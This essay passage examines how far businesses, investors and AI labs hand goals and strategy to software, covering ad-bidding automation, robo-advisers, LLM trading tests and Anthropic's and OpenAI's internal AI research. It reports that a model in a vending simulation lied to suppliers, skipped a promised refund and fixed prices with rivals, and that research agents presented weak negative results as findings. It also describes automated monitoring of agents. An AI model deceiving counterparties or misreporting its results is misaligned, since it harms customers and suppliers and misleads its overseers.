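Competition gives advertisers a strong reason to let software set their bids. Suppose ten people are about to see an advertisement, and one of them will buy a bicycle lamp that earns its maker £20. Corrie can't tell which one, so it bids £2 for each. A rival's software can identify the buyer, so it bids up to £20 for that person and nothing for the others. If bidders from other industries offer 50p for everyone, the rival wins the buyer at Corrie's bid of £2 and keeps £18. Corrie wins the other nine at 50p each, spending £4.50 and selling nothing. Thinking harder about bicycle lamps wouldn't help Corrie, because it can't predict who will buy.

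If Corrie adopts the same software, both companies bid £20 for the buyer and the price rises to £20. Neither profits from the sale, and the platform gets all the gain from the better prediction. Real companies differ in their costs and customers, so they would keep some of the gain. But a company may still have to automate just to avoid falling behind. Average prices have risen as automation has spread. Meta (2026) reported in October that its average price per advertisement had risen 14% in a year, and in July it had attributed a similar rise partly to better-performing advertisements. An advertiser who paid the average price and sold no more lamps per showing than before would have paid 14% more for each sale.

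Competition doesn't fully explain advertisers' loss of control, because Meta itself chose the default settings, merged targeting options and closed campaign types. Meta said its automated revenue reached $60 billion after it changed how people create campaigns, but it also credited advertisers' better results, so the two causes are hard to separate. About two-thirds of the money is still spent outside full automation, even though the default favours it, which suggests that many companies can survive while making some of these choices themselves.

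Bizcommunity's *Warc* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising revenue grew more slowly than the social media market as a whole before 2023, and attributes the later recovery to AI and automated campaigns. So competition between platforms led Meta to automate, and Meta then moved its advertisers to automated campaigns.

Software now handles almost all of the execution of an advertising campaign and much of the allocation of money between audiences and places. It also decides part of the strategy. The sisters may think of Corrie as a company for commuters, but if the system finds that campers buy more lamps, Corrie will gain campers even though no one decided to pursue them. The sisters still choose the objective, from a menu that Meta wrote and that mostly contains things Meta can count. They also still decide their final ends entirely themselves, and a company would gain no advantage in an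 auction by handing those over.

### When the platform does the buying

Usually, the platform sells the advertising space and also runs the software that bids for it. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) describes a platform that takes the advertiser's targets and deploys its own agent to turn them into bids. Outside firms can supply these agents too, but the platform's agent is already available when a small company opens an account.

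Aggarwal and colleagues observe that a bidder that maximises sales within limits usually keeps spending until it reaches one of them. In the table above, the platform earns £1,650 if Corrie's software buys all four spaces and £600 if it stops where the sisters' profit is highest. The software follows the sisters' instructions in both cases, so the platform gains from their loose target without having to deceive them. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls automated bidding the most common way to manage campaigns in modern advertising markets, so this matters to many advertisers besides the sisters.

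The platform's interests sometimes match its customers'. Advertisers who lose money eventually leave, and Meta benefits when a campaign works so well that its owner raises the budget. On the July call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected more of its AI products to charge businesses only when they get results. That would bring the platform's interests closer to its customers' if both agreed on what counts as a result. But a sister who can't tell which sales the ads added and which she would have made anyway won't leave over the difference. So although she has formal authority over the budget, the platform has much of the real authority over what it buys.

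### A forecast from 2023

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a story, which he calls speculative and hypothetical, about how competition might lead companies to hand decisions to AI. In the story, a company's AI spends a year producing targeted advertisements from people's detailed descriptions. The company then realises it would be more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. After months or years without a correction, people stop checking the AI's work. Open-ended tasks like this one lead companies to give AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and competitors that refuse fall behind.

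The first part of Hendrycks's forecast was good. Within about three years, Meta was building advertising tools that needed only a picture and a budget, which is less input than the company in his forecast gave its AI even at the later stage. He also named competition as the cause, which seems right for bidding.

Hendrycks expected companies to give up control as they learned to trust the system. Meta's customers instead found the automation switched on before it had run any campaigns for them. He also described companies that give their own AIs different goals and constraints, with less scrupulous companies gaining an advantage. In advertising, one platform's system bids for both Corrie and its rivals, and the platform sets many of the constraints for all of them. A single change to its settings can therefore remove or restore a choice for millions of companies at once.

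The later parts of the story haven't happened in advertising. The system still can't spend more than its budget or hire anyone. But software is starting to take over the advertiser's side too. Meta (2026) lets AI agents from other companies manage campaigns and run the randomized tests that measure how many sales the ads added. A company's own agent could therefore choose the objective and the budget, and check the results. Zuckerberg wants to build a "business-in-a-box" service that can help people start and run a whole business on Meta's platforms. If the sisters used such a service, software from one company could suggest which lamps to make, sell them, and report on its own performance.

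## Investment portfolios run to a stated objective

Savers were giving professional managers money and written instructions long before advertisers could hand their budgets to software. Managers compete on fees and returns, which clients can compare to within a fraction of a percentage point. If competition forces people to hand over goal-setting as well as execution, it should already have done so in investment.

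### What a mandate leaves to the manager

Suppose the sisters have £400,000 of savings outside Corrie and hire an investment manager. Their contract, called a *mandate*, sets an objective, for example beating inflation by 3 percentage points a year over ten years. It also states how much risk they accept and what they refuse to own, such as tobacco companies. The manager decides what to buy and when to trade without asking them first.

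Clients usually keep good control of the objective. A separate bank holds the shares and bonds, so the sisters can check the holdings without relying on the manager, and they can move the portfolio to another manager within weeks. Excluding an investment often costs little. In 2009 Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk estimated that alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies earned investors roughly 3 percentage points a year more than similar companies. If those companies make up 2% of the market, avoiding them costs the sisters about 0.06 points a year, or £240.

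### One number for the whole portfolio

The level of risk matters much more than the tobacco. Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton worked out the standard rule for it in 1969. Suppose the sisters put a share *w* of their savings into a broad fund of company shares and keep the rest in cash. Let *μ* be the return they expect from the fund above the return on cash, and let *σ* be its volatility, a measure of how widely returns vary from year to year. On average they gain *wμ* a year. The risk bothers them as much as losing *γw*²*σ*²/2 a year would, where *γ* is their risk aversion. Doubling *w* doubles the gain but quadruples the penalty, so the best share is

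*w* = *μ*/(*γσ*²).

With an expected gain of 5% a year over cash and a volatility of 16%, the rule gives these portfolios:

| Risk aversion *γ* | Share in company shares | Expected gain over cash, per year | Loss on £400,000 if shares fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 4.9% | £117,000 |
| 3 | 65% | 3.3% | £78,000 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.0% | £47,000 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.0% | £23,000 |

The manager has to estimate *μ* and *σ*, and estimates of *μ* are never very reliable. But only the sisters can supply *γ*, and when they do, they settle the main decision about their money without choosing any companies. Their *γ* is the short instruction that Christiano and others hope owners could give to AI.

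Getting an instruction wrong does more damage when the instruction is short. If the sisters' risk aversion is 5 and the manager treats it as 3, they hold 65% in shares instead of 39%. By the rule's own measure, this is as bad for them as an extra fee of 0.43% a year, about £1,700. But their average return rises by 1.3 percentage points. Anyone comparing managers by returns would think this one was doing better, so competition over returns doesn't correct the mistake and may reward it.

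### Asking the client

Few people know their own risk aversion, so advisers have to assess it. Human advisers have often done this badly. A 2017 study of Canadian households by Stephen Foerster and colleagues found that advisers steered clients into similar portfolios regardless of age or attitude to risk. An adviser's own portfolio predicted his clients' portfolios well. Advisers also led clients to take more risk, which raised their expected returns, but fees averaging more than 2.7% a year used up the gain.

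Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, use an online questionnaire and a formula in place of a conversation with a human adviser. In an early study, Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019) followed customers of an Indian brokerage that offered a tool for calculating a better mix of shares. Customers who had owned fewer than five companies became better diversified and earned better returns with less volatility. Those who already owned more than ten traded more but did no better on average. The tool also reduced, but didn't eliminate, common mistakes such as selling winners too early and holding on to losers. It did this without changing what customers wanted the money for.

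More than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a client's answer about risk is unreliable. They used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. In 41% of households, the answer changed. The researchers then gave seven language models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk.

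The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points, roughly the gap between a risk aversion of 5 and one of 3. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some households may really have changed their minds, since the financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But the advice moved about as much when the ratings were collected six months apart with no crisis in between.

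This shows how closely the models follow what the client says. Bakshi and colleagues also cite research in which a language model responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. This serves clients who want to set their own goals better than the Canadian advisers did, since those advisers mostly gave clients the same investments they held themselves. But it is also a weakness, because a client may tick the neighbouring box by accident and cannot see what effect that had.

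Telling the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also replaced some clients' stated goals with more typical ones. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%. Asking a single clarifying question worked much better. When a client whose answer had moved by one level could explain that it was a slip, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still followed a change that the client confirmed. The replies in this test were scripted and perfectly clear, which real clients' replies often aren't.

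When a client says nothing about risk, the model has to assume a risk level. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model it tested had its own default. Llama tended towards low risk, Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent, and GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. If a saver asks only "where should I put my money?", her choice of app therefore partly determines her goal.

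The advice people get from AI also depends on how they ask. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own prompts, then simulated what would happen over a lifetime if they followed the answers. The advice from GPT-5.2 would have moved people closer to what economists recommend. More of them would have owned diversified funds, and they would have held less in stocks as they aged and kept larger savings buffers. GPT-5.2 also recommended different proportions of stocks to men and women. *AI Financial Advice* attributes two-thirds of that gap to differences in the prompts they wrote and one-third to the gender labels.

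### Savers who never choose

Many savers never state a goal. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation rose from 49% to 86% among employees with similar lengths of service. Many of the new members kept both defaults, a contribution of 3% of pay and a very safe money market fund, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination.

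Many American employers now use a *target-date fund* as the default retirement investment. A 2007 Labor Department rule encouraged this by protecting employers if the fund loses money. Choosing the fund requires only the year the employee expects to retire. A typical fund holds about 90% of her money in shares when she is 30 and about 50% when she is 65. Given the figures in the table, these allocations imply a risk aversion of 2.2 at 30 and 3.9 at 65.

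The fund companies' path is sensible because a young worker's future wages are a bit like a safe bond, so she can take more risk with her savings. If her remaining wages are worth as much as her savings, a risk aversion of 5 justifies holding 78% of the savings in shares, falling to 39% once she stops work. But her employer chose the fund, the fund company chose the path, and she supplied only her retirement date. Nobody asked her whether her wages are safe or how she feels about losing a third of her pension.

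Target-date funds are the clearest case in investment of goal-setting moving away from the client, but competition had little to do with it. A fund gains no advantage over its rivals by not knowing its members' preferences, and asking them would cost very little. Goal-setting moved because most people don't answer, and employers and lawmakers judged that a reasonable guess was better than leaving pensions in cash or having no pension at all. Employees can still decide for themselves by switching funds, though many never do.

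### Language models that trade

The portfolio rule needs a forecast of returns, and software that reads every headline might forecast better than a human manager. If it did, clients who insisted on approving each purchase would fall behind. Early tests were encouraging. In *StockBench* (2025), language models traded stocks for four months. Most beat buying and holding the stocks, which returned 0.4%, and several earned more than 2%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found models making money in live markets, although none was consistently the best. But in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, success in one market did not carry over to another.

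Longer tests have produced much worse results. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) had six models trade shares in 56 large American companies through three periods: the rising market of 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The test gave the models each headline only after publication and charged realistic trading costs. In 2026 their average returns ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index gained 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0%.

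In 2022 all six models lost less than the index, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. Wang separated skill from exposure by calculating *alpha*, the return left over after subtracting what the market and styles such as growth stocks would have earned. None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero. The models' picks did about as well as random companies from the same industries, and the models earned as much when Wang withheld the headlines.

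Luck probably explains part of the earlier success. Pairs of Wang's runs that used the same model and market, and differed only in a random setting, ended 5.2 points apart on average. A lead of a point or two after four months is well within that gap. Wang tested small and mid-size models with public information, so a firm with its own data and a stronger model might do better.

The models were much better at following instructions than at choosing stocks. When Wang told one of them to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain, its share in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points in every comparison. None of the rules Wang tried improved its choice of companies. A client can therefore control risk through an instruction, and in these tests she gave up nothing by making that decision herself.

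The evidence is more mixed when people invest their own money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two systems run by their own company, in which customers set up AI agents to trade cryptocurrency. In the first, 3,505 customers funded agents with real money for three weeks, and 16% made a profit. In the second, which mostly used pretend money, agents closed 41% of their trades at a gain, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. The company has no commercial reason to exaggerate how poor these results were.

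Customers stated their goals by moving sliders, including one for risk, and by writing a strategy in their own words. A higher risk setting led agents to borrow more to enlarge their bets. But the agents missed the setting's purpose, because the typical bet was five times the agent's deposit whether the market was calm or volatile. Under the portfolio rule, an asset with the same expected return but price swings nearly six times as large should be held at about a thirtieth of the size. In the most volatile markets, losses forced the exchange to close 4.3% of positions, compared with 0.7% in the calmest.

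When a customer's slider settings conflicted with their written strategy, the first system followed the sliders, while agents in the second often followed the text and traded more than the slider allowed. The designers had decided which of the customer's instructions took priority, and most customers would not have known this.

*LiveOption* (2026) tested models on options, contracts whose value can change much faster than the price of the underlying share. Typical returns were negative in every task. None of this evidence suggests that investors must let a language model choose their strategy to keep up. With current systems, they would usually do better with an index fund.

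### Giving up the choice of companies

An index fund buys every company in a published list, usually in proportion to its value on the stock market. In 1991 the economist William Sharpe gave a simple argument for index funds. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs the average pound earns the market return, whether it is in an index fund or run by active managers. After costs, the group with lower costs must earn more on average. If the market returns 7% a year, £100,000 grows over 30 years to about £751,000 in an index fund charging 0.05%, and to about £608,000 with average active managers charging 0.8%.

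Competition over fees has pushed many people to stop choosing companies to invest in, or paying someone else to choose for them. In a 2021 opinion piece for Social Europe, *When capital relinquishes ownership*, the political scientist Bo Rothstein put index funds at almost half of American fund capital by 2019. The software that took over this work is very simple, and it succeeded because it was cheap.

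A committee still decides which companies belong in the S&P 500. When it admitted Tesla in December 2020, funds tracking the index had to buy tens of billions of dollars of Tesla shares, and millions of savers became part-owners of the company without deciding to. But they had chosen their goal, a share of whatever the stock market earns, and the funds delivered it. They could also choose how much to hold in the funds, which the portfolio rule treats as the main decision.

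In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell assumes that the best AI advisers will eventually make all investment decisions, leaving owners to differ in how much they save. Even then, the owner chooses between spending money now and leaving it to someone later. Clients have handed over selection and trading because of fees and returns, and could hand over nearly all the remaining work for the same reasons. But fees and returns don't give anyone a reason to take over the owner's choice about when the money is spent and on whom.

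### The vote that comes with the share

Shareholders can also vote on directors, executive pay and shareholder proposals. The retired teacher has no vote in any of her two thousand companies, because her pension fund is the legal shareholder. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes in director elections at S&P 500 companies. Rothstein's claim that index funds don't exercise ownership power at all is therefore too strong, but his claim that they have little reason to spend money on doing so is more plausible.

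Suppose an index fund holds £1 billion of a company's shares, and careful voting at shareholder meetings raises their value by 1%. The fund's clients gain £10 million. At a fee of 0.05%, the manager gains £5,000 a year, and every rival that tracks the same index gets the same benefit without doing the work. Long before AI was involved, competition over fees made it irrational for managers to pay much attention to how they vote.

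American rules nevertheless led most managers to vote on everything. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who directs investment management at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces this to a 1988 Labor Department letter that treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty. Managers turned to *proxy advisers*, firms that research the issues, recommend votes and can handle the whole process. Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* cites estimates that two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of the market. The teacher had now delegated to her pension fund, the fund to an investment manager, and the manager often to one of these two advisers.

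In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm dropped proxy advisers for its American votes. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reported that an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, would help manage the votes and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) cited an internal memo in which the bank called the move an industry first.

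Accounts differ on how much the AI does. The Daily Upside quotes the memo as describing a tool that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data". Private Banker International reports that it also produces recommendations for portfolio managers, while Mondaq describes an in-house team that makes the decisions with AI's help. In all three accounts, people keep formal authority, though perhaps not real authority.

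Competition doesn't seem to have forced JPMorgan to use AI. If reading up on each meeting took two hours, 3,000 meetings would take 6,000 hours, or 15 people working full time through a ten-week voting season. A manager of more than $7 trillion can afford that. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had complained for years about the proxy advisers' "undue influence", and in December 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to rein them in. JPMorgan used AI to take a decision back from outside firms, though for itself and not for its clients. Wells Fargo also left ISS, moving to a new internal platform built on technology from the company Broadridge.

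The SEC's position so far allows managers to use AI in proxy voting but keeps a role for people. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that the SEC's Daly said managers may use AI to help them decide, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement. Daly also thinks managers needn't always vote, and has discussed when index fund managers might decide not to, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026). Not voting would save money, and it would leave company managers answering to fewer owners.

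AI could also give the teacher back some say in shareholder votes. Two thousand companies holding ten votes each would give her 20,000 decisions a year, which would take 333 hours at a minute each. Software could cast all those votes based on a page of her views on executive pay, pollution and other issues she cares about. Some fund managers already offer pass-through voting, which lets investors choose how their portion of the shares is voted, usually from a few set policies. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices* reports Daly's suggestion that AI could draft recommendations to fit both clients' preferences and the manager's principles. Managers could once reasonably say that asking millions of savers what they want cost too much. Once software can do it for pennies, a manager who still doesn't ask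 is choosing to vote by his own preferences.

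## How far AI takes part in setting direction inside companies

Investors have had little reason so far to let language models choose their strategy, because the models have not chosen well. Likewise, a company that hands its strategy to AI gains an advantage only if the AI chooses better than its managers, or about as well but faster or at lower cost. If the AI chooses much worse, competition favours companies that leave strategy to people, no matter how much of the other work AI does.

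### Simulated companies

In 2024, in one of the first direct comparisons, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues tested 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o at running a simulated car company. Players chose products, prices and investments each year, aiming to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a simulated board. GPT-4o beat even the best people on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had fitted the company closely to earlier market conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the fall in demand during the pandemic.

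Newer models seem better than people at predicting which projects will succeed. In 2026 Felipe Csaszar and colleagues reported on a forecasting contest in which language models, 346 managers recruited online, and three investors with business degrees ranked 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the people scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and combining its forecasts with human ones didn't improve on that.

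If this advantage held for choices like Corrie's between commuters and supermarkets, the sisters would usually lose money by overruling the AI. But the contest covered a narrow part of strategy. Other people had already come up with the 30 projects, and success was measured by a single number available within weeks. The managers also had little personally at stake.

An AI that is good at strategy may act dishonestly if it is given only a financial target. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office shop, also tests models in a longer simulation, in which they start a vending-machine business with $500 and run it for a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,000 for the previous version. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its final bank balance. It lied to suppliers, promised a customer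 a refund that it never paid, and arranged with rival machines to keep prices up. An owner who cared only about money would have gained by handing over strategy, as long as the misconduct was never discovered.

### An AI shopkeeper with an AI boss

Real customers have been harder for AI to handle, and the office shop lost money in its first phase. According to Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) ran the shop with better tools and expanded it to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which could set targets for it, such as selling 100 items in a week. People still decided that the shop should make a profit, but AI now set some of the lower-level objectives.

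The AI chief executive didn't help the business much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item. The chief executive approved roughly 89% of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, refusing more than a hundred. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive had many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses in judgment. Some nights, the two had long conversations about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the business might have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

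Checklists worked better. The staff running the experiment made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led it to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, but more realistic ones. People also had to correct the agents' decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee convinced the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected its chief executive, the people in charge had to give the job back to the AI.

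In a later experiment, Anthropic let agents buy and sell goods for its staff on an internal marketplace, and no agent asked its owner for approval before closing a deal. People can let AI negotiate unsupervised like this and still decide what is for sale.

### What the AI companies measure

Companies that develop AI use it more heavily than almost anyone else, and they compete fiercely. If competition forces people to let AI set direction, that should happen early at these companies.

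In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sorted the work of the company's employees into three levels. Junior staff carry out a task someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. More experienced staff are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and choose their own method. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Claude was already handling much of the work at the first two levels. It wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May and, as judged by another copy of Claude, succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks. Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

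In one of Anthropic's own studies, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model scored 0% if it did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it matched one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which the scoring rules had not required.

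In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating.

The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Deciding covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, so it corresponds to strategy and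 resource allocation at Corrie. Most of the rest is execution, although designing research ideas also involves some strategy.

OpenAI uses the same six headings but describes its progress using job titles. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, relaying *Fortune*, describes a system that can generate research questions itself.

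| Company's category | Part left to people | Levels the AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, level 3, "collaborates" | Close direction, and the decisions along the way | Much of execution |
| Anthropic, level 4, "leads" | A high-level request, corrections and approval | Most of execution |
| Anthropic, level 5, "autonomous" | Little or nothing within the task | Execution, and strategy if the task is deciding what to work on |
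| OpenAI, research intern | Priorities, and judging ideas and results | Execution of well-defined tasks |
| OpenAI, planned AI researcher | Supervision | Execution and part of strategy |

Anthropic's index measures how much people intervene in a task, and a task that AI leads may be minor or decisive. If deciding what to work on makes up 5% of the work, Claude could lead the other 95%, and the index could more than triple, while people still chose every project. But a small rise would matter a lot if it came from the tasks under "deciding". Neither company's measure covers the objective of the whole business, such as how much profit to sacrifice for safety, or what its owners ultimately want.

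OpenAI classified the text its agents produced under the six headings and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction may understate the agents' role in setting direction, because decisions take few words. An agent might write 200,000 words of code for a project and six words advising the team to drop it. Stronger evidence that people still guide the work is that they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

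People also supervise each agent less closely as the number of agents grows. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that software screens every action before an agent takes it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Researchers still see the results of the work they assigned, but software does nearly all the checking on how the agents behave.

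### Checks from outside

The companies built and published these measures themselves, and they have reasons to impress investors and to reassure regulators. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

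METR then studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using unpublished results and staff interviews. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine news report, says METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Researchers mainly used the models as assistants rather than replacements, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work could soon matter more. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

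Even if the speed-up is real, it doesn't show that AI chose the direction. Handing over execution and keeping strategy could have produced it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also supply the strategy in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

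The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. The agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They also allocated their resources badly, leaving hours and more than half of the model credit unused.

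The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended accepting a paper over dozens of revisions, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on, where a good research manager would have started again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failings.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. A person given six days for months of work might have failed too, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the scores were so low that an unlucky choice of graders probably doesn't explain them. In Corrie's terms, the agents were given an objective and could execute, but they did poorly at the strategy and allocation in between.

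Anthropic tested smaller decisions and got a more favourable result. It found 129 moments in real research sessions, from January to March 2026, at which an employee had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the employee's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

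The test favours AI because Anthropic picked moments where the person had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, where the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, and these rates held, the AI would have the better idea in 42% of cases. It would have the better idea most of the time only if she went wrong in more than two-thirds of her decisions. She would do best to choose between its suggestions and her own ideas, provided she could tell which were good.

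### When people become the slow part

If people are slow enough at setting direction, a company might do better by handing it to AI, even if the AI has worse judgement. Anthropic mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. Suppose setting direction takes people 5% of the time in a project, the rest of the work waits for them, and an AI could set the direction instantly. The last column of the table shows how valuable the AI's projects would have to be, compared with the ones people choose, for a company to break even after handing over direction.

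| How much faster AI does the other 95% | Overall speed-up with people setting direction | Share of the time spent waiting for direction | Value the AI's projects need to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 times | 7 | 34% | 66% |
| 100 times | 17 | 84% | 16% |

The best argument that handing over execution eventually forces companies to hand over strategy as well is that speed can make up for worse judgement. If execution is a hundred times faster, a company can come out ahead by letting an AI choose its projects even if the AI is a much worse strategist, whereas it would gain almost nothing from this if execution were slow. At Anthropic, agents already spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from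 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

The argument is weaker if other work can continue while an agent waits for instructions. An employee can instruct several agents in turn, so leaving one waiting for an hour may not delay anything important.

Computing power may matter even more. If a company can afford only 1,000 large experiments a year, choosing them faster doesn't let it run more, so the company whose people choose better experiments wins, even if they take a week to choose. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Speed also doesn't help with worthless projects, such as papers that no conference would accept. But if AI's judgement improves, neither point is a reason to keep people in charge of strategy. Anthropic suspects that judgement about research may be just another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire.

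### Titles and votes

Several companies have announced that an AI has joined their board or become an executive. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The law didn't recognise VITAL as a director, and the firm later described it as an observer. But the directors reportedly agreed not to make an investment that VITAL's analysis didn't support. If they kept to this, the analysis could block an investment even though VITAL had no legal status as a director.

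In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon appointed a virtual person, Tang Yu, as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The company said Tang Yu would speed up work, improve its quality and supply data for decisions. Ordinary office software does much the same. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company made an AI a non-voting board observer. Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025, announcing an AI board member with a vote. One vote changes a result only when the other members are almost evenly split, which is rare on most boards. The AI could still influence the other members through the analysis it gives them before they vote.

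These appointments generate publicity, so an outsider can learn little from the AI's title. It would be more useful to know whether the AI can stop a payment, whether anybody can overrule it, and who chose the question it answered. Company law also limits the authority a title can give an AI. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. Britain requires them to be legal persons, which software is not.

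In a survey published in 2025 by SAP, a software company that sells AI to businesses, 44% of 300 senior executives at large American companies said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what AI told them, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. The survey doesn't show whether they were thinking of decisions about prices, factories or the company's purpose, and executives who say they would trust AI haven't necessarily let it decide anything.

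Records of what people do are more informative. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that people decide what to build while the agent decides how. These are software users, not boards of directors, and people who chose to work in these interactive sessions may be the ones who like to stay involved. But nothing so far shows that companies that let AI choose their direction outperform those that don't.

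### Chess teams

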